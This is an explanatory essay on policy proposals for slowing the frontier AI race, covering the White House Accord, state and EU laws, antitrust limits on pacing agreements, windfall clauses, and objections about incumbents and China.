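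These ties may make rivals less willing to rely on an evaluator's reports, even though they don't show that any evaluator has hidden a problem. Evaluators would depend less on the companies they inspect if a public body chose and paid them, but their work would be no easier. Mills reports that AI companies now run so many partly autonomous agents that reviewing the agents' actions in real time will be extremely difficult.

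In November Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, summarised in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Developers would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, let independent testers examine it, and accept embedded evaluators. The government could block unsafe models, and developers would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

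The waiting period limits speed most directly. If a developer needs six months to build each model with the help of the previous one, a 90-day wait would withhold that help for half of that time. Staff could still use older models, so the next model would probably arrive less than 90 days late. If the rule covered every American developer, none would lose its place to another.

Such a law would probably face a presidential veto. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Trump opposes binding rules. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* gives the Democrats 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to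 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin sees better chances for narrower measures, such as making developers protect their models from theft.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four "layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes in detail:

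- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems;
- an internal team that checks these controls and corrects problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. It also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so one company's audit could be much stricter than another's. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories will meet to set safety standards, and they say it may eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law.

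In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because it audits safety but lets each developer choose its own speed, and developers still gain as much as before by getting ahead. If the accord led every developer to raise its safety work from 5 to 10 percent of its computing power, racing developers in Gan's model would respond by increasing capability research from 50 to 59 percent. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 68 percent. The same safety work with a common rule on speed would lower it to 5 percent. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding but still leave developers free to race.

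This argument is convincing if audits only add safety work, but an auditor whose objections delayed a training run would also slow the developer down. Under the accord, companies are supposed to correct the problems that auditors find, but each company's own board committee decides whether those problems have been corrected, and no one has to publish the results. Rivals therefore cannot use the audits to check on each other, which they would need to do to keep an agreement on speed.

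### What binding laws require

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws for frontier developers that cover testing and disclosure but don't limit how fast they develop AI. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes the EU AI Act's rules on testing models, reducing risks and reporting incidents as a coordinated way of raising the minimum standard of safety. A developer that spends two weeks on a test falls less far behind its rivals if they must run it too. The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, about which most reveal very little.

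California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report on the risks of each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar aims and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

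These laws give companies less reason to hide problems for fear of looking worse than rivals that stay silent. They don't force companies to share the methods that make their models more capable, and California lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. California's definition of a critical incident covers mainly events that cause death or injury, or that show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, so some of the six incidents that OpenAI revealed in September 2026 might not have counted.

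The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every 11 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide revenue, which would be about $1.4 billion at Anthropic's second-quarter rate. A developer in a close race might accept the Californian fine as a cost of being first, but probably not the European one.

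Companies can also comply with a disclosure law without changing how they work. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and thezvi takes this as a sign that a company may submit one document for the law and use another for its real decisions.

### Why an agreement to slow down can resemble a cartel

Competition law is a serious obstacle to Amodei's second step. In a cartel, rivals agree to supply less so that they can charge more. Developers that agreed to slow down would release better models later than they would have under competition, and each could sell its current model for longer without worrying that a rival would surpass it. Customers would go without the better models in the meantime, even if safety was the developers' only motive.

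The main American law against such agreements is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explain that courts apply one of two tests. Under the stricter test, some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output, are illegal "per se", whatever their justification. Under the "rule of reason", a court weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. A court that saw a pacing agreement simply as a restriction on output would apply the stricter test, and the safety argument would probably not help.

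The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978 from a national society of engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price and claimed that cheap work would endanger the public. The court held that the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers could reply that they would still compete on price and limit only the pace of research, but a limit on research can also count as a restriction on output.

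An agreement's legal risk depends heavily on its form. Holland & Knight contrast a joint promise to slow capability development with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much easier to defend. Felstead lists other forms of cooperation, including joint tests, incident warnings, shared methods for making models behave as intended, and pooled computing power for safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, tested each other's models in 2025. Companies can usually defend such projects under the rule of reason if they don't also exchange prices or release plans. Felstead also lists an agreement to pause when a model passes a danger threshold, which is legally riskier because it restricts development.

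Each developer can admit evaluators or pause without an agreement with its competitors. Developers can also jointly ask Congress to limit the pace of AI development, because American courts protect lobbying even when the resulting law would reduce competition. If Congress set the limit, the companies would be obeying a law instead of a private agreement.

An American law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, gives some protection to joint research and to setting standards. Courts judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government within 90 days of signing their agreement face lower damages if they lose an antitrust case. But the law generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict a member's other research, so it would not protect a general limit on the speed of AI development.

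Several people have proposed wider exemptions from competition law. Amodei suggested government mediation or waivers, and Felstead proposes legal protection for safety cooperation, modelled on existing laws for information sharing and joint research. Official guidance would also help. Anthropic asked for it in 2024, the year the American authorities withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Felstead argues that fear of a lawsuit can deter companies from cooperating even where the law allows it. A company that doesn't want to slow down can also use the law as an excuse.

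In 2026 Trump rejected a slowdown but signed an accord under which the leading developers will meet regularly to set standards. Gan cites a law firm's warning that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. The president's signature does not by itself exempt the companies from antitrust law, and only Congress can create a secure exemption. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that government officials had known of and tolerated it.

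### A smaller prize for winning

The windfall clause described earlier, in which developers promise to give away much of any extreme profit from AI, leaves them free to choose their own speed but reduces what they gain by winning. In the model by Bova and colleagues, it lowers enmity, which measures how much a developer minds losing to a rival. If the winner gives away a share t of the prize, enmity falls from e to

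e × (1 − t)/(1 − t × d).

Here d measures how little the developers value the causes that receive the money. It is 0 if they value a donation as much as keeping the money and 1 if they consider it worthless.

Suppose two developers have an enmity of 1 and value a donated dollar at 60 cents, so d = 0.4. If the winner gives away half the prize, enmity falls to 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. A leader that is 0.2 ahead can then choose a safety level of 0.32 instead of 0.2 without losing the race. If the winner gives away everything, enmity falls to 0. Neither developer minds losing to the other in that case, so neither has a reason to skimp on safety.

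Developers might agree to a clause that gives away the whole prize because it can leave them better off. Without the clause, two developers with an enmity of 1 face a 67 percent chance of disaster when skill varies little (µ = 1 in Armstrong's model). They are equally likely to win, so if winning safely is worth 1, each can expect half of 0.33, or about 0.17. With the clause there is no disaster, and each values the donated prize at 0.6. Developers who were less hostile and cared less about the causes receiving the donation might refuse. At an enmity of 0.5, each can expect about 0.44 without the clause, more than the 0.3 at which they value the donation.

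Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only once every developer has signed, so that nobody gives up profit while a rival keeps racing for the full prize. They also find that developers rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. A developer may still want to withdraw after winning, however. In a partial precedent, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment in 2019, with anything above that promised to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in 2025, and a cap that a company can remove as it grows more valuable does little to reassure its rivals.

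In Gan's model, a smaller prize would also slow the race. If the winner's share of the industry's gain falls from one half to one quarter, developers cut capability research from 50 to 8 percent of their computing power, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. If the winner's share rises to three quarters, the probability rises to 81 percent. A tax on extreme profits could similarly slow the race without depending on the winner's goodwill, but only if governments could collect it.

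### Effects on prices, information and safety

In the table, E marks answers based on evidence of what companies have done or on the terms of a rule, and A marks answers based on argument or a mathematical model.

| Attempt | Prices | Information sharing | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Little direct effect (A) | Evaluators see more, but companies want control over what they publish (E) | Broken promises become easier to detect (A) |
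| Agreement among developers to slow down | Could rise or fall (A) | Developers must reveal their pace to each other (A) | Less danger if all comply (A) |
| White House Accord | Little direct effect (A) | No duty to publish audits (E) | More checks, but little reason to slow down (A) |
| EU and state laws | Small extra cost for large developers (A) | Duty to report risks and incidents, with limited access to trade secrets (E) | A common minimum, but no limit on speed (E) |
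| Legal limit on speed | Could rise or fall (A) | Inspectors need to know each developer's pace (A) | Less danger without losing ground to domestic rivals (A) |
| Windfall clause | No reason for the winner to charge less (A) | Less to gain from secrecy (A) | Weaker reason to hurry (A) |

The entries in the safety column are based on what the rules say and how companies have responded, not on measured reductions in danger. Most of these measures are too recent to have a track record.

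Whether slowing down lowers prices depends on whether developers keep competing for customers. In the earlier invented example, a developer had to charge $3 per million tokens to recover $1 billion in training costs. If slower progress doubled the number of tokens it sold before the model became obsolete, it could break even at $2. Chips no longer used to train new models could also serve customers, which would push prices down further. But if an agreement on speed helped developers avoid competing on price, they could keep charging $3 and take the extra dollar as profit. Either way, customers would wait longer for better models.

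A windfall clause does not stop the winner from charging a monopoly price. Suppose the winner would earn $10 billion at a high price and $8 billion at a lower one. If it must give half away, it keeps $5 billion at the high price and $4 billion at the lower one, so it still prefers the high price, and its customers would in effect be paying for the donations.

### The objection that rules protect large companies

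The American Conservative argues that strict rules would create a cartel, because only rich, established companies could afford to follow them. A compliance programme costing $20 million a year would take 20 percent of revenue at a company with $100 million in sales, but less than 0.1 percent at Anthropic. When Amodei called for compulsory testing in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to secure its dominance.

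One reply is to exempt small companies. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large AI developers as companies, instead of regulating particular models or uses. They argue that rules tied to a model's features, such as the computing power used to train it, would soon be outdated. California already applies its strictest duties only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the legal publication Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly said that rules should spare smaller companies that don't work at the frontier.

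This answers the objection for a start-up, but less well for a company trying to catch up with the leaders. That company must still build expensive controls once it grows large enough, and a uniform speed limit could keep it behind. Rules that apply only above a certain level of capability would let it catch up, but would also let more developers reach that level.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects more to who would make the rules than to having rules. He agrees that commercial pressure can increase the danger and calls the present race a recipe for the worst outcomes. But he doesn't think an industry should police itself, especially when the company proposing the plan is winning. He would have public authorities set the limits and choose the evaluators.

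### The objection that foreign rivals would carry on

American rules do not bind Chinese developers in China, so a slowdown in the United States could let them take the lead. An international agreement would solve this, but both governments have shown little interest in Amodei's plan. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected it and that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

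Amodei replies that the United States can slow down and still protect its lead by restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and by preventing theft and unauthorised distillation of American models. Slower American progress would also give Chinese developers less to copy. thezvi thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety work, but he estimates that Chinese models are only six to twelve months behind. A slowdown that long would use up the whole lead unless the restrictions slowed Chinese developers by about as much. A delay of 60 to 90 days is much easier to defend because it would use up only part of the lead.

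The restrictions could also make an international agreement harder to reach, since China may see them as proof that pacing is meant to keep it behind. Wiblin instead expects tighter chip controls to strengthen the American position in treaty negotiations. Either could happen, depending partly on whether the United States offered to relax the controls in return for limits that both sides could check.
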